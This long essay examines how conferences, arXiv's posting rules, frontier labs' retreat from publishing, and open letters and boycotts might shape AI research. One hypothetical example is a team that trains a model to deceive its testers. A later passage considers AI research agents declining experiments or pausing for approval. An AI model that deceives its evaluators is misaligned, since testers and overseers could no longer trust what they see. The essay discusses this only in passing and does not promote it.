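Some papers have become influential without acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue. ICLR 2020 rejected RoBERTa, in which researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington improved the training recipe for the language model BERT. It stayed a preprint and became one of the most cited papers in language research. OpenAI's 2017 preprint *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also never published at a peer-reviewed venue, describes a training method that the company later used for ChatGPT. Both papers are general capability work from groups whose preprints people read regardless of acceptance. Examples like these also leave out rejected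 preprints that nobody noticed, such as those by students.

### What a refusal still costs

Preprints have removed one old risk of rejection, that a rival will publish the same result first. Rejection now mostly delays publication. Rastogi and colleagues note that similar conferences have a deadline roughly every three months, so an author gets about four attempts a year.

Suppose a paper has a 26.6% chance at each attempt, ICML's acceptance rate in 2026, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of acceptance within four attempts is

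1 − 0.734⁴ ≈ 71%.

If the first conference refuses a paper on ethical grounds whatever its merits, three attempts remain and its chance of acceptance falls to 1 − 0.734³ ≈ 60%. For a strong paper with a 60% chance each time, the fall is only from 97% to 94%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a paper that one committee dislikes is more likely to displease the next. Still, refusal by a single conference only slightly reduces a good paper's chance of acceptance, and the reduction becomes large only if the other venues refuse the paper too.

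The loss depends on who the author is. A doctoral student may have to graduate or apply for jobs with one fewer paper. A preprint helps if a future employer has read it, but the ICML survey suggests that preprints are seen less often when they come from less prominent institutions, whose students presumably need the help most.

An assistant professor faces the same problem at tenure, though the experts who write letters for the committee can praise a preprint. A full professor loses little, but often has a student co-author who loses more. A company researcher may lose nothing if the employer cares more about the product. Some companies skip both arXiv and peer review and publish reports on their own sites.

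Refusals therefore have the most effect on people at the start of their careers, who have the least say over what their group studies. Refusals could still shape the field slowly, if students avoided a topic and the next generation of professors had never worked on it, but they would have little effect on the people who lead today's large projects.

### arXiv as a gatekeeper

While conferences have been accommodating preprints, arXiv has been tightening its own entry rules, mainly because of a flood of text written with AI.

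| Since | Rule | Whom it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science review articles and position papers need acceptance by a journal or conference first | Authors of surveys and arguments |
| January 2026 | First-time posters need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field | Newcomers and people from other disciplines |
| May 2026 | A one-year ban for leaving unchecked AI output in a paper, then peer review before posting | Authors with invented references or stray chatbot remarks |
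| October 2026 | Two submissions per person per calendar month | People who upload many papers |

Before January, an email address from a reputable institution was enough to submit a first paper to arXiv. Library Learning Space quotes Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, as saying the rule changed because fraudulent submissions had increased.

The ban is the harshest of these rules. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a single offense is enough if a moderator flags it and a section chair confirms it, though the author may appeal. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible". arXiv's examples, reproduced by 404 Media, include a chatbot's offer to make further changes to a summary. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that it also uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers. A critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"*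 (2026) doubted that the staff could keep up.

arXiv's ban penalizes misconduct more heavily than most conference rules do, since a conference rejection affects only one paper. The banned author can't post anything, in any subject, for a year, and after that their papers must pass peer review before they can be posted. But arXiv, like ICML, reserves its heavy penalty for carelessness that it can prove from the text, such as an invented reference, which a moderator can recognize without any view on where AI research should go.

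The monthly limit is easy to get round. Rejected papers count towards it, according to The Insider (2026), but arXiv counts a joint paper only against the person who uploads it. Five co-authors who take turns could post ten papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI tools.

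Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv is accidentally turning into a journal and that the time volunteers have available now determines how much science enters the record. The argument is partly convincing, since someone who works with AI agents may produce three good papers in a month. But arXiv's staff and moderators received almost 9,000 support requests that September, and the server would be harder for everyone to use if it stopped filtering.

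### Are arguments about risk harder to post?

The rule on position papers, which arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), matters more for this subject than its bureaucratic wording suggests. Consider three hypothetical papers:

- A team describes a faster way to train language models and reports its experiments.
- A second team trains a model to deceive its testers and measures how often it succeeds.
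- A third team argues, without experiments, that researchers should not build systems they cannot reliably stop.

arXiv would treat the first two as research articles and could announce them within days. The third is a position paper, so its authors need acceptance at a journal or conference first, which usually takes months. If a moderator took the paper for an opinion piece or for information about a political cause, arXiv would typically decline it.

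So the rule makes arguments about risk harder to post than capability results, but it applies to position papers on any subject. A position paper in favor of building larger models as fast as possible faces the same obstacle, and The Decoder reports that research papers on the social effects of technology are unaffected. arXiv maintains that the rule is not new, since its official list of accepted content never included reviews or position papers and moderators had let them in at their discretion.

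The effect is uneven because much of the case against building an uncontrolled superintelligence consists of arguments and surveys, while papers on faster training almost always include experiments. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, from 2023, would probably count as a review article today. The January rule adds another obstacle, since a philosopher or lawyer who has never posted in a computer science section has to find an endorser there.

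Conferences have thus gained influence over the wrong papers if the aim is to discourage dangerous work. A rejected paper that makes an argument about risk cannot go on arXiv until another venue accepts it, while a rejected paper on a training method is probably there already.

The practical harm is limited. Authors can add an experiment, or post the argument on a blog or in a university archive such as the Stanford Digital Repository, which issues a permanent identifier immediately. Meanwhile, they lose a place in the daily arXiv lists that their colleagues read, and presumably the attention of accounts that share papers from there. Moderators also have to use judgment in borderline cases. The study of the two X accounts, for example, has "Position" in its title but consists largely of statistics.

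### Is criticism faster on social media?

Defenders of preprints can reply that the same openness exposes bad work sooner. A reader can object on the day a paper appears, months before any review is public, while the authors still have time to change it. Do and colleagues interviewed a researcher who changed topics after comments on Reddit, which gives this argument some support.

It is easier to show that preprints and social media spread work quickly than that they bring it substantive scrutiny. Weissburg and colleagues counted citations, which do not distinguish praise from objections, and the accounts they studied exist to point out interesting papers. If a paper's own matched reviewers had seen it beforehand in only one case in twelve, most preprints probably receive no public comment. Both accounts also leaned heavily towards work with American affiliations, though the affiliation data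 exaggerate this somewhat.

Authors can also ignore a critic on social media, who, unlike a reviewer, cannot lower a paper's score. Apart from organized campaigns against particular papers, such criticism can only embarrass authors, and only if colleagues see the objection and agree with it. Luccioni and colleagues also worried that making ethics reviews public could bring unhelpful public engagement into the process. They relayed a concern that online promotion sways reviewers, at a time when NeurIPS had no explicit policy on such promotion.

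arXiv has a slower and more durable channel for objections. A critic can post a short comment on a particular paper, under the usual moderation, and its authors may post a reply. Each critic gets one comment per paper and has to put later points into a new version of it. This suits a disputed proof or dataset. It does not suit someone who objects to a whole line of research, because such a comment needs a single paper to attach to, and a general argument is a position paper again.

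## What the labs' retreat from publishing does to conference influence

Reviewers, arXiv moderators and critics on social media can object to research only if there is a paper describing it. The frontier labs used to publish papers on most of their major advances, but since 2019 they have disclosed less and less about how they train their best models. This has made it harder to meet the fifth condition, that the people doing the work submit to the venue.

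### From GPT-2 to the six-month embargo

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper on the design and results but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

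OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gave pages of test scores but left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power, the data and the training method. Nobody could have rebuilt GPT-4 from this report, whereas two computer scientists from Brown University had rebuilt something like GPT-2 from its paper within six months.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing research. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to convince several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. In an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release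 of AI Research* (2025), one researcher says, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI built its own models on it, as The Logic recounts.

The trend has continued into 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, states that frontier labs "are disclosing less" and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. Companies now introduce new models mainly with model cards or system cards, which they write themselves to describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

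Some observers also saw a retreat from open science when DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that most of the original authors have moved to other projects, many of them built around the Gemini language model, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors have left the company. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* gives a milder explanation, that the system had largely done its job and outside researchers were already carrying the work forward. Either way, the episode concerns how DeepMind assigns its staff and is only weak evidence about what it publishes.

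### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for withholding technical details. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change.

What a lab withholds is probably better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. A lab mainly worried about safety would keep a dangerous method secret for as long as it stayed dangerous, but would publish its models' weaknesses, perhaps after a delay, so that others could fix them. A lab mainly worried about competitors would keep useful methods secret until rivals caught up, and would also withhold embarrassing results.

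DeepMind's reported rules fit the commercial pattern better. A fixed six-month embargo makes sense for a trade secret that loses value over time, but it makes less sense for a dangerous method, which is usually still dangerous six months later. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that it does publish on security flaws, after giving the affected company a chance to fix them. Capacity, a technology news site, reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, made a similar complaint in an internal email about his company's reluctance to release findings that made AI look bad.

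Anthropic has the policy closest to a safety rule. *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 statement of research strategy, says the company generally does not publish work aimed at making AI better at all kinds of tasks, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. Such work is almost exactly what this field would call general capability work. So one frontier lab already treats publishing it as something a responsible developer avoids, although the lab continues to do the work and sells the results. The policy also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributes.

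### What the counts show

Companies' share of conference papers has fallen, and the fall seems to have started before the commercial race that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 11% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two general AI conferences. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since. In natural language processing the peak came a little later, at 36% of papers in 2022, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025).

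Companies could have published more papers each year and still lost share to universities, because the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* warns that a drop in funded work at conferences need not mean less industry presence, and suggests that companies are moving to cheaper and quicker outlets. The figures also combine frontier labs with chipmakers, banks and hospitals that employ a few researchers.

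In a July 2026 preprint, Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis counted the papers led by each of 317 AI startups valued at $1 billion or more, as Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports. More than half (166) had never led one. OpenAI received 39.4% of all the citations in the sample, presumably in large part for older work, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers. The count leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are not startups, and research whose authors did not disclose their employer.

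There seems to be no systematic count of how many leading models have a peer-reviewed paper. The hand-picked list below gives a rough idea.

| Model | Developer | Released | Main paper or document | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2018 | NAACL paper | Yes |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | Company report | No |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | Journal article | Yes |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | NeurIPS paper | Yes |
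| PaLM | Google | 2022 | Journal article | Yes |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | Company report | No |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | 2023 | Company report | No |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | 2024 | Model card | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | *Nature* article | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | System card | No |

Four of the five models released before 2023 have a peer-reviewed paper, compared with one of the five released since. A different list would give somewhat different numbers, but few of the best-known American models from the later period would probably have one.

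The labs still publish a good deal about safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five leading companies and six universities. The companies increasingly focused on alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing before release, and gave less attention to what happens once people use the models. If a conference receives mainly this work from the frontier labs, its reviewers see the part of the labs' research that raises the fewest objections.

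### Developers who still publish the details

Chinese companies that release their models' weights are the main exception. DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its V3 model, including the number of chips and the hours they ran. In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek added information on training data and safety in response to the reviewers, which suggests that reviewers can get details from a frontier developer that wants the publication. But DeepSeek had released the model's weights eight months earlier, so the review could not have affected the release.

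Conferences have also rewarded these companies. In 2025, ACL gave a best-paper award to a DeepSeek team for a way to process long texts with less computation, and NeurIPS gave one to Alibaba researchers for improving an internal component of language models. Both papers are general capability work. Conferences that want to discourage such work would first have to stop giving it their top awards.

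Older counts also show a strong Chinese presence. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks Microsoft Research Asia first among companies with 612 papers, followed by Alibaba with 544 and Microsoft's other laboratories with 407. It counts only 57 for Google, which is hard to believe because Google Research (2025) listed more than 140 papers at ICML 2025 alone. The first count probably either covers conferences where Google publishes little or misses many of Google's papers.

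Google's list for ICML contains a lot of mathematical theory, but also several methods for running large models faster, so its researchers have not stopped publishing capability work. It also includes a position paper titled *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. DeepMind's declared purpose is to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, but Google evidently did not stop an employee from co-writing a criticism of that goal. ICML's papers were due in January 2025, so the list is not evidence of how the embargo that the Financial Times reported in April affected publishing in later years.

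Coakley and colleagues checked papers for seven items that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, data and hardware, and found that since 2018 papers with company authors have documented them more often than purely academic ones. They suggest that companies now publish mostly work that no longer gives them an edge. That would explain the better documentation, and it would also mean that conferences mostly receive methods that companies lose little by sharing.

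### What conferences can still offer the labs

Conferences have less to withhold from a company that doesn't need to publish, but the company may still want access to young researchers, publicity through sponsorship, speaking slots, and recognition for its staff.

Access to recruits seems very valuable to the labs. In July 2026 The Information reported from ICML in Seoul that young researchers with new or nearly finished doctorates were constantly queuing at OpenAI's booth. The queue shows that OpenAI wants to be at the conference and that conferences gather the people it wants to hire. But the researchers were there to meet OpenAI, so removing the booth would disappoint them at least as much as it would disappoint the company, which can also find them online.

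Organizers have refused sponsorship at least once. In March 2021, ACM FAccT suspended its relationship with Google after two leaders of the company's AI ethics team lost their jobs. The dispute began when Google wanted a paper on the dangers of large language models withdrawn, and the paper appeared at the conference anyway. There is no public sign that the suspension changed anything at Google, which sponsored ICML at the Diamond level in 2025. FAccT is small. A joint suspension by NeurIPS and ICML would be more noticeable, but they would have to replace the money.

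Recognition is harder for a company to buy elsewhere, because its value depends on the company having no say in who receives it. At NeurIPS 2024 Sutskever accepted an award for a ten-year-old paper and gave a widely discussed talk on the future of AI. He had by then left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose single declared goal was safe superintelligence and which had published no research. He still wanted, or at least accepted, an honor from a conference. Withholding it would have lowered his standing somewhat but would not have slowed his company's work.

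Researchers' wish for recognition probably matters most when they choose an employer. In the mid-2010s, as The Logic describes, American technology companies hired many university researchers and let them keep publishing as part of the deal. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times in 2025 that being unable to publish is a career killer. In the Ioannidis preprint, 38% of the company authors also held an appointment at a university or research institution, where publications still count.

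However, the people who leave often go to companies that are no more open. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and two of his colleagues moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. These choices suggest that publishing was not their main concern. Salaries that Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* calls "astronomical" compensate researchers for publishing less.

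Investors seem to care even less. The correlation between a startup's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, practically zero. A conference's disapproval could influence a lab through its employees, but it would hardly affect the lab's share price.

Conferences seem able to change what authors disclose when the demand is specific and authors lose little by complying. Coakley and colleagues compared documentation trends before and after five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists or similar guidelines. Improvement sped up in only 15 of 35 comparisons, no better than chance. The exception was hardware: at NeurIPS, the share of papers that described their hardware rose by about 0.8 percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist and by almost 12 points a year after it. Authors lose nothing by naming a graphics card, whereas a frontier lab that revealed how it trained its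 best model would give up its main advantage.

### Lab employees who run the conferences

Many conference organizers work for companies. NeurIPS appointed Stephanie Hyland of Microsoft Research and Emanuel Moss of Intel as its ethics review chairs for 2026. Three of the four program chairs who replaced the impact statement with a checklist in 2021 worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft. Hiring partly explains this. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) links companies' over-representation at major AI conferences to researchers leaving universities, and cites studies that found research narrowing to fewer topics and methods as industry expanded.

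Conferences have some influence over the companies through the employees who review for them. An employee who has spent a summer deciding which papers need an ethics review takes that experience back to work. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure, and it may partly explain why Microsoft and DeepMind cited the NeurIPS process when they set up their own ethics reviews. Even if a lab no longer submits its best methods, it still has staff who know what reviewers would say about them.

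It also creates a conflict of interest that the usual rules do not cover. Conferences keep reviewers and chairs away from papers by their own colleagues. But a rule against work towards an uncontrolled superintelligence would not concern any particular paper, and a chair employed by a frontier lab would help decide whether the employer's central project is respectable. A chair from Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, would have a similar conflict. This matters even if everyone acts in good faith, because a chair can sincerely believe that such a rule is vague or unenforceable (it may well be) and also benefit from that belief.

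Excluding lab employees from such decisions would remove the conflict but also many of the people who understand the work, and the labs could then dismiss the rule as the work of outsiders. A reasonable compromise would let employees advise on the wording and leave the vote to people without a financial stake. Finding such people may be hard, since a professor may consult for a lab, hold its shares or depend on its computing credits.

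### Does secrecy make dangerous work slower or only less visible?

Advocates of more publication argue that secrecy prevents outside review that might catch problems. Before the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos came to light, Ioannidis criticized the company for making claims without published research. His preprint raises the same concern about AI products in medicine, where an unverified tool could spread even if it did harm. DeepMind's reported suppression of unflattering results lends the argument some support, since a company that can choose which weaknesses to reveal has a reason to reveal only minor ones.

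Someone who fears uncontrolled superintelligence may see an advantage in the same secrecy. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation, but to people who want AI to develop more slowly, that is a point in their favor. A general capability method that stays inside one company cannot speed up every other developer, and ethics reviewers have no category for this kind of acceleration.

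How much secrecy slows progress depends on whether outsiders need the hidden method to make the next advance. Suppose ten improvements must come one after another, DeepMind and outside researchers take turns finding them, and DeepMind withholds each of its five for six months. The outsiders wait five times, so the whole sequence takes 5 × 6 = 30 months longer for everyone, including DeepMind. If the two sides can work in parallel, the outsiders run about six months behind and nobody is delayed more than that.

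The few real cases suggest that secrets do not last long. Two people rebuilt GPT-2 in half a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results. Employees also carry knowledge to new jobs, as Shazeer and Jumper did. These cases are a biased sample, because a secret that nobody has rediscovered does not make the news, but they are consistent with secrecy lasting months rather than years.

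Even if secrecy provides useful time, the lab that keeps the secret gets that time and can use it to continue training stronger models. People worried about loss of control presumably want nobody outside the lab to learn the dangerous method, and somebody outside to be able to check what the lab does with it. Publication in a journal or conference cannot provide both, but confidential review might. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to share further technical details with third parties, who would advise it on the trade-off between openness, competition and safety. This falls short of peer review because OpenAI chooses those advisers, whereas authors normally have no say over who reviews their paper.

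### When AI systems do the research

Professional norms are based on the assumption that people do the work. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work. But even if the true share were half as large, it would have grown more than tenfold in six months.

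In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, without sending them through a conference or journal first. That is 11% of the number of papers ICML accepted in 2026. At arXiv's limit of two submissions a month, one person would have needed thirty years to post them all. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a dispute between leading mathematicians over OpenAI's claim to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It links the dispute to wider fears about invented references and manipulated data in AI-written papers, and to the need for people to keep verifying results.

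Mathematical results are the easiest to check, because a computer can verify a formal proof without knowing who wrote it. But checking most machine learning results means rerunning the experiments. The science chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that frontier agents score below 20% on tasks that ask them to replicate whole papers. Such systems can therefore produce papers faster than they can check them, and human reviewers, who already have too many papers to read, would have to do the remaining checking.

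An AI system that does research has no career for a colleague's disapproval to damage. If a conference bans the system, the company can submit the next manuscript under someone else's name or publish it on its own site. Disapproval can affect only the people who set the system's tasks, and there will be fewer of them per piece of research as automation advances.

A norm could become stronger or weaker if AI systems take over most of the work on a project. Suppose that 200 researchers work on it and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing to continue or warning the outside world. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. If only 20 people remain, it falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. But 20 people are easier to identify and persuade than 200, and each would be harder to replace. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about critical actors applies here, since nobody else on the project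 would need to be persuaded. However, the few who remain will probably be the ones most committed to the project.

Automation may also cut off the supply of people who learn the norms. Students learn what their profession approves of by submitting papers, answering reviewers and working as interns. In July 2026 The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher rated GPT-5.6, a new OpenAI model, above most human interns at AI research. If labs hire fewer beginners, fewer of their future staff will have cared whether a conference accepted their work. The conferences would also lose reviewers, because ICML and others draft them from the people who submit papers, and an AI system that writes 722 papers adds no reviewers.

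A developer could instead write a rule into the system, so that a research agent declines certain experiments or stops to ask for approval. The rule could borrow its wording from a conference's code of ethics, and it might work more consistently than professional disapproval, since every copy of the agent would follow it equally. But it would still be a policy that the company could change overnight without telling anyone, and the person who gave the order would not lose standing among colleagues when the agent refused.

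## Petitions, boycotts and open letters

Researchers can also help form professional norms by jointly condemning work, without waiting for a conference to write a rule. They sign open letters or boycott an institution, refusing to work with it until something changes. Unlike a conference rule, collective condemnation can reach people who never submit a paper. But signing a letter takes little effort, and the target can often ignore the signatures just as easily.

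### Letters against a paper and a model

In May 2020 Harrisburg University announced that a Springer book series would publish a paper by university researchers who claimed their software could predict criminality from pictures of faces. In an open letter to Springer, opponents called the research "neo-phrenological", after phrenology, the pseudoscience of reading character from the shape of the skull. The Coalition for Critical Technology, the group behind the letter, saw the paper as one example of a wider trend, according to its *Who We Are*.

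The group wanted Springer to withdraw the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. It argued that these statistics are badly flawed, partly because the justice system treats people of color more harshly. A model trained on them would learn whom the police arrest and the courts convict rather than who commits crimes. VentureBeat reported more than 1,000 signatures, and iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped* later reported more than 1,500.

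Springer did not publish the paper, but it said at the time that an editor had already decided to reject it after peer review. If so, the letter did not cause the rejection. It may have discouraged other publishers from taking similar papers, but that is much harder to observe.

The second case concerned GPT-4chan, a language model released in June 2022 by Yannic Kilcher, who runs a YouTube channel about machine learning. He had trained it on more than three million discussion threads from a forum full of racist and sexist posts, and had let it post over 30,000 messages there without telling users that they were reading a bot. Vee (2022) points out in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and produce similar posts.

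Hugging Face, which hosted the model, soon restricted access to it. Fortune (2022) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, announcing a first version of the restriction on June 7 and calling the experiment on the forum "pretty bad and inappropriate". Two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, organized a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. By July 5, 360 people had signed it, including staff at DeepMind, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

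The petition seems to have followed the bot's removal, judging by Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Hugging Face probably removed the bot in response to critics who had complained on its message board and on social media. The signatories wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure" but did not call for any specific action. They conceded that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech in order to detect it.

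The signatories wanted to create a norm. They began by regretting that the AI community lacked shared norms for developing and deploying language models, and argued that its members should at least condemn clearly irresponsible practices. It is hard to tell whether this worked. Few researchers had done anything like the condemned conduct before, so a lack of imitators would prove little.

### Two boycotts of institutions

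Machine learning researchers were used to reading and publishing papers for free when Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal due to start in January 2019. Thousands of them pledged not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) gives a count of more than 2,500 signatures by May 9, 2018. Six days later there were about 3,000, according to the *Science* report excerpted by Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?*

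The journal launched anyway and is still publishing. Its publisher, Springer Nature, had a strong reason to go ahead, since it was telling investors at the time that its brands let it charge premium prices. The threat was also weaker than it looked from the number of signatures, because the signatories were withholding work the journal had never had, and most of them published mainly at conferences. Springer Nature could look for authors in medicine or robotics who had not signed.

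An earlier protest had been more successful. In 2001 the editorial board of the *Machine Learning* journal resigned and founded the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Thomas Dietterich, the contact person for the 2018 pledge, was one of the 40 people who signed the resignation statement, according to Techdirt. The editors withdrew work that the old journal depended on and gave authors another place to publish, neither of which required the publisher's agreement.

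The other boycott of 2018 targeted the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's top universities, which had opened a research center with the arms company Hanwha Systems that February. Park (2018) reports in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the company's chief executive spoke of combining AI with existing "weapons systems", and that one of the center's four main tasks was navigation for an unmanned submarine.

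Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organized the boycott of KAIST. Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, reproduces the letter and the names of its 56 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories were professors in 30 countries and territories, but none worked in South Korea. They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They had sought this assurance before publishing the letter.

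KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied that the university had no intention of developing such weapons and would not do so. Walsh at first thought the reply left some questions unanswered. He then consulted the others, and they ended the boycott on April 9, five days after the letter's release. Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) describes the boycott as only "threatened", since KAIST had answered before anyone had to cancel much.

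The signatories can take credit for KAIST's public assurance, but it is less clear that they changed any research. KAIST told reporters that it would continue its defense research and its work with Hanwha. However, it removed the news of the center's opening from its website and began to describe Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm". Both changes are signs of stigma, so the letter had some effect.

That force did not last. In 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* reported the opening of a center at KAIST for self-driving military vehicles. In July 2025, KAIST agreed with the weapons maker LIG Nex1 to host a "Defense Autonomous Systems Research Center", according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation*. KAIST already ran a center for military swarms, where LIG Nex1 worked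 on combat that pairs crewed and uncrewed systems. KAIST now advertises work that resembles what it played down in 2018, though this doesn't necessarily break its promise from that year, because a person may still decide when to fire.

### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

In a handbook published on March 23, 2026, NeurIPS refused to review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. Unlike the weapons clause in its code of ethics, this rule excluded authors because of their employer, regardless of what they had written. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers far more organizations than NeurIPS is legally required to exclude. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that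 these included dozens of Chinese entities. The rule would have shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime.

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on March 25. The Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily reported that it urged all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for or submitting papers to NeurIPS, and that it would remove the conference from its catalog of recommended venues if NeurIPS did not correct the rule. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on March 26 that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although the rule did not affect her.

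On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of technical professionals, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS. CAST's *Statement* (2026) also bars researchers from presenting papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements when they apply for CAST projects. This makes acceptance at NeurIPS less valuable to a Chinese researcher's career.

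NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day, as Baptista reported for Reuters. The organizers apologized and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only people and organizations on the US list of Specially Designated Nationals, whom the conference had already excluded, and their representatives.

The protest almost certainly explains the speed of the reversal. It may not explain the reversal itself, because if the link was a mistake, the organizers would have had good reason to correct it once somebody pointed it out. They also risked losing many authors and reviewers from China. An analysis cited by The Wire China found that in 2025 China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS.

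CAST kept its penalty after the apology. One Chinese scientist, a former area chair, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. The KAIST signatories had said in advance what would end their boycott, and they ended it when that condition was met. CAST named no such condition, so NeurIPS could not get the penalty lifted by making concessions.

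### What the successful letters had in common

| Case | Target | Who could comply | Cost of complying | Threat to withhold work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminality paper, 2020 | One paper | The publisher | Low | None | No publication, but the publisher said it had already rejected the paper |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | One person and his model | Hugging Face, though the signatories asked nothing of it | Low | None | Hugging Face had apparently acted already |
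| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | One journal | The publisher | High | Yes, but mostly of work the journal did not have | The journal launched |
| KAIST, 2018 | One research center | The university's president | Low | Yes | A public assurance within days, while defense research continued |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | One rule | The organizers | Low | Yes | Reversal within four days |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A goal of the whole industry | Governments acting together | Very high | None | No prohibition |

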